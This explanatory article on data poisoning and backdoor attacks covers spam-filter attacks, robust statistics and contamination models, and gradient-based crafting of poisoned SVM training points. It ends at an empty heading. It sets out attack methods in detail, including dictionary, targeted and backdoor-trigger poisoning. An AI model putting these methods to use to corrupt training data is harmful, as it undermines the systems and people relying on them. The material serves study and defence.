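# Data poisoning, backdoor attacks and robust statistics

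## What is data poisoning, and what is the attacker trying to achieve?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data. The attacker adds examples or alters existing ones so that ordinary training produces faulty behaviour. A backdoor is a form of poisoning whose effect stays hidden until an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Statisticians had studied estimation from partly corrupted samples for decades before anyone attacked a learning system in this way, and many defences against poisoning use their methods.

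Such attacks are possible because of how developers gather data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts ordinary computer security, which uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders out, with dataset building, which often accepts data from them. An attacker can put corrupted files on the web and wait for a harvesting program to collect them, or send examples directly to a system that learns from its users. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from conversation, and users taught it offensive statements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) counts this as a real-world case of poisoning.

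### How examples shape a model

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes, for instance an email to "spam" or "legitimate". In supervised learning, developers build it from a training set of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input, described by measurable features such as the words in a message, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The classifier $f_\theta$ has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is: usually zero when the prediction matches the label and larger the further off it is. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, describe learning as the choice of the function with the smallest total loss over the training set. Dividing by $n$ changes nothing about which function wins, so one can equally write

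$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Developers then check the trained classifier on a test set of examples not used in training. Training and testing this way assumes what Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, meaning that the data the classifier later receives come from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker who writes part of the training set violates that assumption.

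For most modern models, nobody can solve the minimisation directly, so training proceeds in small steps. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each example pushes the parameters with weight $1/n$. Training settles where these pushes cancel. Adding a new example shifts the parameters to a new balance unless its own gradient at the old one is zero. The weight $1/n$ is small in a large training set, but the attacker chooses the direction of a poisoned point's push and, within limits, its size. The attacker can also make many poisoned points push the same way, whereas the pushes from clean data are not coordinated.

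In a neural network classifier, the earlier layers turn the input into a vector of internal activations, called the representation, and a final layer assigns that vector to a class. Developers often download the earlier layers already trained and train only the final layer on their own data. An attacker can then focus on the representation an example produces and much less on how the example looks to a person.

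### Three goals, one spam filter

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by then. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). If $s$ is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and $h$ the share of legitimate ones, the raw score is $s/(s+h)$. The filter smooths this value, combines the scores of up to 150 words in a message, choosing those furthest from 0.5, and classifies the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) shows that this word counting can also be described as minimising a loss, which is taken from a simple probability model of how often each word turns up in spam.

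Suppose a spam filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and one of the spam. The word's raw score is about 0.05. If an attacker adds 100 messages labelled as spam, all containing the word, the score rises to about 0.83. The same attack on a common word, present in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam, raises its score only from 0.20 to 0.23. Rare words are therefore easier to corrupt, and those that appear mostly in one class are also among the words the filter relies on most.

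An attacker may want to make the filter useless. This is called an availability attack, or an indiscriminate attack, and it raises the error on ordinary inputs generally. Nelson and colleagues sent messages containing a whole dictionary, so that after retraining almost any word counted as a sign of spam. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, about 100 attack messages containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people type. The spammer profits when users who keep losing real mail switch the filter off and then see the advertisements.

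A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a rival's bid to end up in the spam folder. The contractor sends spam containing words the bid will probably contain, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. In their experiment, they added 300 such messages to a clean inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. They tried only 20 target emails, so the percentage is rough, but classifications changed more often when the attacker guessed more words.

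If the spammer could get messages labelled "legitimate" into the training set, they could plant a backdoor by including the same few dozen invented words in each one. Real correspondents don't use those words, so the filter would handle ordinary mail as before, and a test on that mail would show nothing wrong. The spammer could later add the invented words to an advertisement, and their low scores would reduce its total enough for it to reach the inbox. Nelson and colleagues did not run this attack. They allowed attack mail into training only as spam, but noted that attack mail labelled as legitimate could enable more powerful attacks.

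The terms "integrity" and "availability" have shifted in meaning. Barreno and colleagues (2010) classify attacks separately by the kind of harm and its breadth. An integrity violation lets hostile input through, an availability violation blocks harmless input, and either may be targeted or indiscriminate. Under that scheme, the attack on the rival's bid is a targeted availability attack. Later surveys, including Cinà and colleagues', use "availability" only for indiscriminate damage and classify targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity violations. Under this later convention, the attack on the bid is simply a targeted attack.

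### Poisoning and evasion

Barreno and colleagues (2006) distinguished causative attacks, which alter the training process by influencing the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and look for mistakes the classifier already makes or probe it for information. Most spammers never touch the training data. They misspell the words that give them away, or pad an advertisement with words typical of honest mail, hoping the existing filter will let it pass. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), researchers now more commonly speak of poisoning and evasion.

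In 2010 Barreno and colleagues restated the difference between evasion and poisoning as a game. The defender moves first and picks a training procedure. In the exploratory game, the attacker then chooses only the data on which the trained classifier is evaluated. In the causative game, the attacker also influences the training data. An evader has to disguise every message and leaves the filter unchanged for everyone else, whereas a poisoner changes the filter itself, so it may misclassify mail from people with no connection to the attacker.

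According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. NIST also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly, for example as a supplier of ready-made models.

### What the attacker knows

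Biggio and Roli break the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm (including the loss it minimises), and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, but has to collect substitute data from a similar source, train a stand-in model on it, and design the attack against that model. A black-box attacker is said to know nothing, but Biggio and Roli doubt that this is ever strictly true, since anyone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures knows that its developers trained it on animal pictures. Cinà and colleagues add a component missing from earlier lists, which is whether the attacker knows in advance which test inputs the model should get wrong. They find that some attacks work only when the attacker does.

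The attacks on the spam filter show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Nelson and colleagues represent this knowledge as the probability, for each word, that it will appear in the victim's next legitimate email. In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the total score of a message that contains it. Adding more words therefore never hurts the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the next email should include every possible word, in practice a whole dictionary, while one who knows the email exactly needs only the words in it. The dictionary attack and the attack on the rival's bid are therefore the same attack, carried out with different amounts of information.

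Researchers mostly assume a well-informed attacker, even when they think one is unlikely. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues followed standard security practice and treated the algorithm as common knowledge. They doubted that keeping the training set secret would help much, since an attacker who knows the subject can guess much of the data. In 2010 they added that they would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate one. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper on a widely used type of classifier, Biggio and colleagues concede that it is generally unrealistic to expect an attacker to know the victim's exact training data. They assume it anyway, because it allows a worst-case analysis and because a real attacker could use a substitute sample from the same distribution.

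The white-box assumption matters most when someone is testing a defence. A defence that stops an ignorant attacker may work only because the attacker knows so little. NIST describes a history of this in research on evasion, where stronger attacks later broke defences that their designers had tested only against weak ones. However, white-box success rates are a poor guide to how often poisoning succeeds in practice. They also don't establish the worst case, since a better attack using the same knowledge might do more harm.

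### Four limits on what the attacker can change

The most obvious limit on the attacker is the number of poisoned points, usually stated as a share of the training set. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2010 that if the attacker has arbitrary control over all the training data, it is hard to see how the learner could learn anything useful. What matters, then, is how small a share the attacker needs. Cinà and colleagues, who sorted about 45 attacks on image classifiers, call a share of up to 10% small and one of up to 30% medium. It also matters whether the attacker can only add points or can also remove clean data, a distinction that contamination models in statistics define precisely.

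The number of poisoned points can be a misleading measure of an attack's size, however. When dictionary messages made up 2% of the training mail in Nelson and colleagues' experiment, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together. A limit on the number of points therefore does little to constrain the attacker without a limit on features, which restricts what each point may contain. For images, this is often a perturbation budget, the largest change, measured in a stated norm, that the attacker may make to any one picture, set low enough that a person would not notice. In other cases, the limit comes from the application. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write any message body but not the headers, and malicious software must still work after its author disguises it.

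Poisoning attacks also differ in how they treat labels. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned point has a label that a human would accept, so checking labels offers no protection. The dictionary attack is clean-label, since a message consisting of a dictionary is junk and a user who marks it as spam is right. Barreno and colleagues give an example in which the poisoned message is correctly labeled as legitimate. A spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so after training on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it is more likely to let the spam through.

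Finally, attackers differ in whether they can change the test input. The contractor in the bidding example cannot, because the rival writes the bid, so the contractor can only interfere with training. A spammer writes the messages that the filter will judge and can put a trigger in them. Goldblum and colleagues use this difference to classify attacks, separating training-only attacks from backdoors.

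### Attacks before 2012

Theoretical work on poisoning came before practical attacks. In 1993 Kearns and Li studied a learner that must reach an error rate of at most $e$ while an adversary controls a share $\beta$ of its examples, and proved that in general the adversary can prevent this once $\beta \geq e/(1+e)$. For a target error of 5%, controlling just under 5% of the examples is enough. The first practical attacks on learning systems were evasions. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, got spam past simple filters with a few changes of wording. Poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against programs that learned to recognise computer worms from samples of network traffic. Newsome, Karp and Song attacked one called Polygraph by putting the same irrelevant features into every worm sample it trained on. One of its learning methods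 treated those features as essential, so it missed worms without them. Chung and Mok attacked a similar program, Autograph, using a machine that scanned the network until Autograph flagged it as infected. The machine then sent traffic resembling legitimate requests, and the rules Autograph derived from that traffic blocked the real ones.

The SpamBayes attacks came two years later, and Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) and Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied the poisoning of anomaly detectors, which model normal activity and flag whatever departs from it. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2012 that earlier work on poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors, which overlooks the attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter. The attackers of Polygraph, Autograph and SpamBayes had all used the rule each program followed to work out by hand what to feed it. The 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues on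 support vector machines instead used gradients to search for a damaging training point.

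## Is a poisoned training set the same thing as a contaminated sample in statistics?

A poisoned training set fits the statistical definition of a contaminated sample, in which most points come from the distribution under study and a small share come from somewhere else. The mathematics is the same whether the foreign points were added by malice or by mistake. The statisticians who began this work were thinking of mistakes. Hampel's early survey of the field, *Robust Estimation* (1973), lists wrong decimal points, copying errors and accidental measurements of the wrong population. Hampel estimated that 5–10% of the values in an ordinary data set are wrong, and a spot check of medical data in one clinic had found 8–12%.

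### Tukey's and Huber's mixtures

Such errors would matter little if standard methods tolerated them. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed that some of the most common ones do not. He considered samples from the mixture

$$F(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(x) + \varepsilon\,\Phi(x/3),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A share $\varepsilon$ of the points comes from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the spread. These are mild outliers, and many of them look like ordinary data. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ they raise the variance of a single observation from 1 to $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$. The efficiency of the mean then falls to about 70%, according to Hampel, so the best estimator for this mixture would need only about 70% as many observations to be as accurate. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 6% of the values before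 averaging keeps an efficiency above about 95% for every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1. The standard deviation is more fragile than the mean. On exactly normal data it measures spread more efficiently than the average absolute deviation does, but a contamination of 0.18% is enough to reverse the order.

Huber (2002) writes in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how sensitive conventional procedures are to seemingly minor departures from their assumptions. Tukey argued that analysts will notice gross departures anyway, so the dangerous ones in practice are those they can barely detect or cannot detect at all. A poisoner who wants to avoid notice looks for these hard-to-detect departures.

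Tukey fixed the shape of the contamination. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, which Peter Huber published in 1964 and a 1992 collection reprinted, the contamination can take any form. Each point comes from the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ is arbitrary. This is now called Huber contamination. The statistician wants an estimator that does well even for the worst possible $Q$, which amounts to planning against an opponent who chooses $Q$. In his *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992), Hampel credits the paper with the first general definition of what it means for a statistical model to hold only approximately.

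Huber's estimators lie between the mean and the median. Each is the value $\theta$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i - \theta) = 0,$$

where $\psi$ determines how hard a point at a given distance pulls on the estimate. With $\psi(x) = x$, the pull grows with distance and the solution is the mean. If $\psi(x)$ is simply the sign of $x$, every point pulls equally hard and the solution is the median. Huber let the pull grow up to a distance $k$, for instance 1.5 standard deviations, and kept it constant beyond that. Training a model by gradient steps also balances the pushes of individual examples, so Huber's rule is a cap on how hard any one example can push.

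### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Hampel introduced the idea in the late 1960s, and Donoho and Huber adapted it to finite samples in 1983. The mean of $n$ points has a breakdown point of $1/n$, because one point far enough away can move it anywhere. A trimmed mean that drops a share $\alpha$ of the points at each end breaks down once the contamination fraction exceeds $\alpha$, since some of the outliers then survive the trimming. The median has a breakdown point of one half, because the middle value stays within the range of the clean data as long as they are the majority. No estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data when every point is shifted equally can do better, because with half the points poisoned there is no way to tell from the sample which half is clean.

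But a high breakdown point is a weak guarantee, because an estimate can move a long way without breaking down, and a poisoner rarely needs to move it without limit. Huber remarks that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5%. A second measure, the influence function, describes the damage from small contamination by giving the rate at which an estimate changes as weight is put on one added point.

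### Addition and replacement

If an attacker can only add points, adding $\varepsilon n$ of them to $n$ clean points gives a set of size $(1+\varepsilon)n$, of which the poisoned share is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. To make the poisoned share of the final set equal $\varepsilon$, the attacker must add $\varepsilon n/(1-\varepsilon)$ points. Papers differ on which quantity they call $\varepsilon$. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) measures it against the final set, whereas *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) measures it against the clean sample. The difference is slight for small attacks. In the spam attack on a rival's bid, 300 poisoned messages joined 5,000 clean ones, which is 6% of the clean sample and 5.7% of the final set. If an attacker doubles the size of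 a data set, the figures are 100% and 50%.

An attacker who replaces points also chooses which clean points disappear. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the strong contamination model. The sample starts as $n$ independent points from the true distribution. The attacker inspects them and changes any $\varepsilon n$ of them. The learner receives all $n$ points without knowing which ones have changed.

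Suppose an attacker adds 50 poisoned points to 950 clean ones drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has mean and median 0. If the poisoned points all lie far to the right, at a distance $x$, the mean moves by $0.05x$, which has no limit. The median is the middle of the 1,000 values, and because the poisoned points are all at the right-hand end, it falls at about the 500th of the 950 clean points. That is their 52.6th percentile, or 0.066 standard deviations above the true median, and moving the poisoned points further out doesn't change it.

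Under replacement, the attacker starts with 1,000 clean points, removes the 50 lowest and adds 50 far to the right. The median moves to about the 550th of the original points, which is the 55th percentile, or 0.126 standard deviations. Removing a point on the left shifts the median by half a place, and so does adding one on the right. A replacement does both, so it shifts the median almost twice as far as an addition.

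The deletions help the attacker only because the attacker chooses which points to delete. If 50 clean points were picked at random and replaced with high values, the remaining 950 would still be a fair sample, and the median of the full set would again be at about their 52.6th percentile.

The same arithmetic gives the largest possible shift for the other estimators, in standard deviations of the clean data, when 5% of a large final sample is poisoned.

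| Estimate | Addition | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | no limit | no limit |
| Mean after dropping 10% at each end | 0.089 | 0.163 |
| Huber's estimator, $k = 1.5$ | 0.091 | 0.174 |
| Median | 0.066 | 0.126 |

Contamination moves the median least, but on clean normal data the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean for the same accuracy. Estimators between the mean and the median need fewer observations than the median but protect less against contamination.

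Most of the poisoners described so far can only add data. A spammer can send mail to a user but cannot delete the user's old messages. Replacing data requires write access to the stored set, which an insider or an intruder might have. A label-flip attack is a limited kind of replacement, which learning theorists study as agnostic noise. A defender who is unsure which attacker to expect can plan for replacement, because a guarantee that holds when a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is replaced also holds when additions make up the same share of the final set.

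### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theorists arrived at similar models for classification. They use Leslie Valiant's PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, where a learner receives labelled examples and must, with high probability, produce a rule with a low error rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of attacker in this framework. Under malicious noise, which Valiant proposed in 1985 and Kearns and Li developed, the attacker gains control of each example independently with probability $\varepsilon$ and can replace it with anything, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced, the attacker sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt.

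Malicious noise is in effect a form of addition, because the clean examples are lost at random. Nasty noise is the same as strong contamination, except that in its standard definition the number of corrupted examples is random, with mean $\varepsilon n$.

The two attackers can force different amounts of error. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on a region that contains a share $m$ of all inputs. Under malicious noise, clean examples from the region make up $(1-\varepsilon)m$ of the training set. The attacker can use the whole share $\varepsilon$ on examples from the same region with the opposite labels. If $(1-\varepsilon)m = \varepsilon$, both labels occur equally often there, and the learner cannot tell which rule is right. The attacker can therefore force an error of

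$$m = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

or about 5.3% when $\varepsilon$ is 5%. This is the 1993 bound of Kearns and Li, solved for the error instead of the attacker's share. Under nasty noise the attacker only needs to flip half the labels in the region, so a share $\varepsilon$ is enough to spoil a region of size $2\varepsilon$, or 10%. Blanc, Huang and colleagues give these as the lowest errors that a deterministic learner can guarantee under mild conditions. A learner that makes some of its decisions at random can do better.

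With unlimited computing time, a learner can keep its error proportional to $\varepsilon$ under either kind of noise, so replacing clean examples raises the error by at most a constant factor. For learners that must run in a reasonable time, Blanc, Huang and colleagues find that the effect of replacement depends on what the learner knows about the inputs. If the learner must work for every input distribution, they can convert an efficient learner that withstands malicious noise into one that withstands nasty noise at the same rate, with at most about $\varepsilon$ of extra error. Deleting clean examples amounts to changing the input distribution, which such a learner can already handle.

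If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between adding and replacing examples can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist, as is standard in cryptography. In the proof, the labels of certain examples encode a secret key using an error-correcting code. An attacker who can only add examples can contradict a label that reveals one bit of the key, but the learner then receives both labels and can treat that bit as missing. An attacker who replaces examples can flip the bit undetected. The code tolerates many missing bits but very few flipped ones, so the learner recovers the key when the attacker adds examples but learns nothing when the attacker replaces them.

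Blanc, Huang and colleagues describe this construction as artificial and leave open whether a natural problem behaves the same way. They also show that the gap is at most a factor of two for learners whose output stays the same when someone adds one input twice with opposite labels. Against such a learner, an attacker can cancel a clean example by adding a copy with the opposite label. An attacker who can only add examples can therefore imitate a replacement with two additions, one to cancel the old example and one to insert the new one.

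### Does it help the attacker to see the data first?

In the median example, an attacker who adds points does not need to know the sample, because the far right is always the best place to put them. In other problems, the best attack depends on which clean points were drawn. An adaptive attacker sees the clean sample before choosing the corruption, while an oblivious attacker knows the true distribution and the learning algorithm but must choose the corruption before the sample is drawn. Huber contamination is oblivious addition in which the poisoned points must also be independent of one another. Blanc, Lange and colleagues note that security researchers use "data poisoning" for the adaptive version.

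A coin-tossing example shows how much more an adaptive attacker can do than an oblivious one. An algorithm is given many tosses of a fair coin and reports whether the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker, who acts without seeing the tosses, can hardly affect how often the answer is yes, because the clean tosses make the remainder unpredictable. An adaptive attacker can count the heads first and then change the total by up to 99 to produce either answer.

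A simple change to the procedure removes this advantage. The learner collects a larger sample of $m$ points, lets the attacker corrupt it, and runs the original algorithm on $n$ points drawn from it at random. The attacker can design the corruption around the full sample but does not know which points the algorithm will use. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that this works for any algorithm when the attacker can only add points. They also proved that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, need no modification under any standard kind of corruption. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) extended the result on random subsampling to attackers who delete points, replace them or change their labels.

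The equivalence requires more data. In Blanc and Valiant's theorem, $m$ grows as $n^4$, multiplied by the squared logarithm of the number of values to which the attacker might change a point. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 points, $n^4$ is already a trillion, so the theorem mostly concerns what is possible in principle. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because in the worst case the sample must grow to at least about the square of its original size. Blanc and Valiant's example is a learner that must estimate how many different values a uniform distribution can take. If there are $N$ possible values, repeats start to appear after about $\sqrt{N}$ draws, and the learner can estimate $N$ from their frequency even if an oblivious attacker deletes some of the data. An adaptive attacker can delete the repeats, and the learner then needs roughly $N$ draws.

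The theorem also gives no useful guarantee when the attacker has infinitely many values to choose from. Lechner and colleagues show that the equivalence can then fail completely. They give a class of distributions that a learner can estimate from clean samples but not when an adaptive attacker adds points. An oblivious attacker cannot make such a class unlearnable by adding points, because *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) gives a general method for making any learner that works on clean samples robust to oblivious addition. No similar method exists for deletion, because some classes that are learnable from clean samples stop being learnable when even an oblivious attacker can delete points. Lechner and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and computers store data with finite precision, so the failure of the equivalence matters more for theory than for practice.

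In more ordinary problems, whether the attacker is adaptive or oblivious matters for some tasks and not others. To estimate the mean of a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions to within a distance $\alpha$, the learner needs about $d/\alpha^2$ samples against either attacker. Canonne and colleagues report that the same appears to hold for estimating covariances and for linear regression. They found a difference when the learner only has to test whether the mean is zero or at least $\alpha$ away from zero. On clean data this takes about $\sqrt{d}/\alpha^2$ samples, far fewer than estimation. With so few samples, much of the data is chance variation, and an adaptive attacker can line up the poisoned points with it. When $d$ is very large, the adaptive attacker forces the learner to collect about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many samples as the oblivious one does, even if both can only add points.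 However, the test that exploits the oblivious attacker's ignorance is too slow to run in practice, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that no efficient test can match it.

The difference is again small when the learner chooses between two fully specified distributions. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies a test that limits how much evidence any one point can contribute, much as Huber's estimator limits each point's influence on the estimate. If the test withstands an oblivious attacker who can shift the distribution by $2\varepsilon$, it also withstands an adaptive attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$.

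These results bear on whether keeping training data secret helps developers. Canonne and colleagues suggest that secrecy could be a partial defence wherever oblivious attackers are weaker than adaptive ones. Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that private data are not much more robust than public data. They disagree mainly about what counts as a large difference. If a developer had to square the sample size to make up for publishing the data, they might never get that much data. For estimating means or fitting linear regressions, though, secrecy seems to gain almost nothing, which supports the doubts about secret training sets that Barreno and colleagues expressed in 2006.

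### An accurate estimate and a wrong prediction

Contamination models describe well what a poisoning attacker can do to a data set, except when the attacker makes small changes to every point. The models limit how many points the attacker may change but allow any change to those points. If an attacker alters every image in a training set by an invisible amount, the contamination fraction is 100%, so guarantees based on these models offer no protection.

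They also rest on assumptions about the clean data. The median example works because the clean points come from a single symmetrical distribution, whose middle is the quantity of interest. Hampel warned that robust methods do not suit every problem, and gave average income as an example. A few very large but genuine incomes contribute much of the average, so an estimator that discounts them measures a different quantity. Training sets also contain many rare but genuine examples, such as the unusual words a spam filter relies on.

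The larger mismatch is in the goal. A statistician wants a parameter close to its true value, or a rule with few errors on average, and the theorems guarantee these. An availability attack aims to raise the average error, so a guarantee of low average error defends against it directly. A targeted attacker, however, may need only one wrong prediction. Suppose a system labels a measurement "high" whenever it exceeds the training median. If 5% of the training points are poisoned, the threshold moves by at most 0.066 standard deviations, which is a good result for the statistician. But a shift of that size changes the label of every measurement between the old and new thresholds, about 2.6% of all measurements, and the attacker succeeds if the target is among them.

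With many features, a small error in the parameters can matter more. A linear classifier computes a score $\theta \cdot x$ from an input $x$. If poisoning changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the score can change by as much as

$$\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert.$$

An input with 10,000 features, each of size about 1, has length about 100. A parameter error of length 0.05 could change that input's score by about 5 if the attacker can align the error with the input. An error of the same length in another direction might leave the prediction unchanged, and a bound on the error's length allows either outcome.

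The guarantees apply even less to backdoors. The PAC framework measures the error rate on inputs drawn from the clean distribution, where the trigger almost never occurs. A spam filter could therefore meet a very strict bound on that rate and still let through every message that carries the trigger.

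## How does an attacker find the most damaging training point?

For some learners, the most damaging point is obvious. An attacker can shift a median by adding a point far out on one side, or mislead SpamBayes by filling a message with words. With images, the attacker has to search, because even a small image has hundreds of pixels and the damage it does depends on how they all combine with the rest of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how gradients can guide that search.

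### The support vector machine

A linear classifier assigns an input to one of two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, according to the sign of a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Many choices of $w$ and $b$ may separate the same training data. The support vector machine (SVM) takes the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points. Since real classes overlap, the usual version lets some points violate the margin at a price, and minimises

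$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point on the correct side with a score of magnitude at least 1, and it rises linearly as the score gets worse. A correctly classified point has a loss of 0 if its score has magnitude 3 and a loss of 0.5 if its score has magnitude 0.5. A misclassified point with a score of magnitude 2 has a loss of 3. The constant $C$ sets how heavily the total loss counts against the width of the margin.

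The solution has the form $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where each training point has a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. Points beyond the margin have weight 0, so deleting them would not change the solution. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary have the full weight $C$, and points exactly on the margin have weights in between. The ceiling $C$ resembles the cap in Huber's estimator, but it limits only the weight. Each point contributes $\alpha_i y_i x_i$ to $w$, and this contribution also grows with the size of the point's features, so one poisoned point with very large features can turn the boundary a long way.

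### Two optimisation problems, one inside the other

The attacker fixes a label $y_c$ and looks for the features $x_c$ that do the most harm. To measure harm, the attacker draws a separate validation set of $m$ examples from the same distribution as the training data, because the aim is to cause errors on new inputs. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x_c} \; L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big),$$

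where $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM that results from training on the clean data together with $(x_c, y_c)$. The attacker maximises one loss, knowing that the learner will respond by minimising another.

The training point $x_c$ affects the validation loss only through the trained classifier, so an attacker who tested a small change to each pixel of a 784-pixel image would have to retrain the SVM 784 times before taking one step.

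Biggio, Nelson and Laskov avoided this by working out how the SVM's solution responds when the attack point moves slightly. Write $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$ and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K_{ij}$, and let

$$g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1 = \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1$$

measure how far a point lies beyond the margin. At the optimum, $g_i$ is positive for points of weight 0, zero for points on the margin, and negative for points of weight $C$. The weights also satisfy $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j = 0$.

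These conditions must still hold after the attack point has moved. If the move is small enough, no training point changes group, so every weight of 0 or $C$ stays as it was. That includes the weight $\alpha_c$ of the attack point itself, which lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Only $b$ and the weights of the points on the margin can adjust, and they must do so in a way that keeps those points on the margin. With the subscript $s$ for the points on the margin and $\partial$ for the derivative with respect to one feature of $x_c$, this means

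$$Q_{ss}\,\partial\alpha_s + y_s\,\partial b + \alpha_c\,\partial Q_{sc} = 0, \qquad y_s^{\top}\partial\alpha_s = 0.$$

There is one equation for each point on the margin and one more for the sum of the weights, which matches the number of unknowns. The solution is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \partial b \\ \partial \alpha_s \end{pmatrix} = -\alpha_c \begin{pmatrix} 0 & y_s^{\top} \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc} \end{pmatrix}.$$

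The matrix does not depend on which feature moves, so a single inversion serves all 784 pixels. The chain rule then gives the slope of the validation loss, to which only validation examples with a positive loss contribute:

$$\partial L = -\sum_{k:\,g_k<0} \big( Q_{ks}\,\partial\alpha_s + \alpha_c\,\partial Q_{kc} + y_k\,\partial b \big).$$

### The search

The attacker starts by copying an example of one class and giving the copy the other class's label. In each round, the attacker retrains the SVM with this point included, computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point, and moves the point a small fixed distance along that gradient. An incremental training method reduces the computation in each round by updating the previous solution. The search ends when the validation loss stops rising noticeably.

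The steps have to be small because the gradient is valid only while no training point changes group. The search stalls if the attack point moves beyond the margin on the side of its new label, because its weight is then zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. The loss surface can have several peaks, and the search may stop at a minor one. With a linear classifier, the loss can rise without limit as the point moves outwards, so Biggio, Nelson and Laskov confined the point to a box.

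The method also works for curved boundaries. An SVM uses its inputs only through the products $K_{ij}$, and developers can replace these with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. A common choice is $\exp(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2)$, which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. Using a kernel is equivalent to mapping the data into a space with many more dimensions and drawing a linear boundary there. In the derivation above, the attack point's features appear only in the derivatives of $Q$, so the attacker only has to substitute the derivative of the new kernel. The 2012 attack produces an actual input, whereas earlier attacks on kernel methods placed the poisoned point in the high-dimensional space, where an attacker has no practical way of putting real data.

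### One image among a hundred

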